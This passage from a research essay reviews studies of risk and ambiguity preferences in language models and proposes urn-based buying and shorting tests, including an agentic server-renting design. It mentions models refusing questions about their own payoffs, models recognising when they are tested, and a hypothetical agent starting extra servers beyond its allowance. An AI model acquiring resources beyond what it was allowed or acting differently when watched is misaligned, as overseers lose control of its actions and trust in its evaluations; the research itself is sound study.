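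Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question about its own tokens and 70 per cent of those in stories about AI systems. In the story about autonomy, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option did. An agent with a no-trade interval would not respond to the order, so these refusals are not good evidence of inertia. Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis.

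Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, link risk neutrality to training. They compared 20 models with 360 people, using gambles that resembled classic ones but did not copy them, to reduce the chance of recall. Among the leading models, the choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected payoffs, while the correlations for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were below 0.5. Reordering the options or describing gains as losses also changed the conversational models' choices much more than the reasoning models'. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

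Ge and colleagues tested a case between known and unknown odds, in which the prompt listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of stating the probabilities. All the leading models then behaved less like the payoff maximizer, but the change was moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones.

This could reflect errors in estimating the odds as well as ambiguity aversion. A sharper test would elicit the prices at which a model would buy or short an asset after histories of different lengths. Suppose the asset pays $100 for a success, and a maxmin agent learns as in the earlier example of repeated draws from an urn. After 15 successes in 20 trials, its no-trade interval is about $60 to $73. After 75 successes in 100, it is about $71 to $75. An expected-utility agent switches from buying to shorting at a single price in each case.

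### When the payoff is computing power

Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that more tokens would mean more GPU cores (processing power for running AI), stronger steering of future answers towards helpful behaviour or, when the model was choosing for a person, more money. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts that followed, 18 were towards the sure amount.

Six of the 20 shifts concerned GPU cores, and five of those were towards the sure amount. When the cores were for the model itself, only Opus 5's and Kimi K3's certainty equivalents changed reliably, falling by about 0.5 and about 0.3 tokens respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices did not change in response to any of the consequences.

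These shifts do not show that the models were reluctant to acquire computing power, because both options offered cores and no answer let the model decline them. An agent would also choose the sure amount if it badly wanted a guaranteed minimum of computing power, or if extra cores had diminishing value for it. The choices are not evidence about ambiguity either, because the prompt stated the odds.

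In the story about autonomy, an AI could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the sure 14, although the gamble's expected value is 45. Its stated reasons were that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that human oversight could catch its errors. If those were its actual reasons, its choice was closer to a refusal and did not show risk aversion, because it did not regard more autonomy as better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the same expected value and took the gamble over a sure 34.

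A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its choice, and its choice may not predict what it would do as an agent. The models in these tests neither received cores nor gave up anything for them. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with their behaviour in agentic tasks, and that models can often tell when they are being tested. A model that prefers a sure allocation in a test might still start extra servers when a long task is running late.

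### Buying, selling and leaving things alone

A reluctance to act could also come from a bias towards the status quo or towards inaction. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which language models showed a stronger omission bias than people, but notes that the research used only 13 pairs of stories and few model families. The stories were moral dilemmas, and a model that favours inaction in a moral dilemma might still readily buy an asset.

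*CogBias* (2026), a collection of tests for biases in language models, puts omission bias (a bias towards inaction) and status quo bias in the same category, although psychologists have separated them in experiments on people. The difference matters for inertia because the two biases can lead to opposite choices. If a server's lease renews automatically, both favour keeping the server. If the lease expires unless the agent renews it, omission bias favours letting it expire and status quo bias favours renewing it.

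Tak and colleagues came closest to measuring both sides of a trade. They asked models for the highest price they would pay for an everyday object, such as a mug, and the lowest price at which they would sell it if they owned it. People usually ask more to sell than they would pay to buy. All the models did the opposite, on average, which is hard to reconcile with inertia around the status quo. If a model will buy a mug for up to $10 and sell it for as little as $8, someone could sell the model a mug for $10 and buy it back for $8. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may lead models to quote fair prices that ignore their own interests.

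Selling a mug one owns also differs from shorting an asset, and a mug's value does not depend on unknown odds. No study appears to have asked a language model for both a buying price and a shorting price for an uncertain asset.

### A test with two prices

Such a test could adapt Mukerji and Tallon's comparison of two assets. Each asset pays $100 if a ball drawn from its urn is red. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the unknown urn holds between 30 and 70 red balls out of 100. At each price, the model can buy one unit, short one unit or do neither. The test then repeats the offers for the unknown urn, but with the model already owning an asset that pays $100 if the ball from that urn is black.

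The table shows the prices at which five kinds of agent, all with linear utility, would take no position. A single figure means the agent switches between buying and selling at that price, with no interval in between.

| Agent | Known odds | Unknown odds | Unknown odds, already owning the black asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, even odds | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rank-dependent, weight of 0.6 on the worse outcome | $40–$60 | $40–$60 | $60 |
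| Maxmin, red between 0.3 and 0.7 | $50 | $30–$70 | $70 |
| Bewley, red between 0.3 and 0.7 | $50 | $30–$70 | $30–$70 |
| Smooth, very small trades | $50 | $50 | Between $50 and $70 |

The known urn shows how much of an interval is due to known risk, much as the known-odds experiment did in Dembo and colleagues' comparison. The black asset distinguishes maxmin from Bewley preferences because a maxmin agent, unlike a Bewley agent, pays more for a hedge.

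A model that had merely learned to avoid unknown urns might also refuse the hedge. Offering the red and black assets as a pair to a model that owns neither would help distinguish this behavior from a Bewley agent's. The pair pays $100 whatever the urn contains, so a Bewley agent would buy it at $95, but a model that avoided anything connected with the unknown urn would not.

Each price needs a separate conversation, because offers shown together could hedge one another, as limit orders do. The order of the options should vary, and refusals should count separately from decisions not to trade. Repeating the test with assets that pay $10 and $1 would help distinguish maxmin from smooth preferences, since the range of prices at which a smooth agent doesn't trade shrinks faster than the payoffs. For a human comparison, *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk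 and Ambiguity* (2026) records the stakes that people placed on urn bets, which can stand in for buying prices but not for shorting prices.

The same design could test what an agent does as well as what it says it would choose. An agent working on a long software task could have a budget, some servers and a market where it can rent more or lease out its own. The experimenter would vary the prices, how much the agent knows about each server's output and whether a new server would offset a weakness in the existing ones. An agent with maxmin preferences would pass up servers with ambiguous output at moderate prices when its other work was secure, but rent them at the same prices when they hedged against that weakness.
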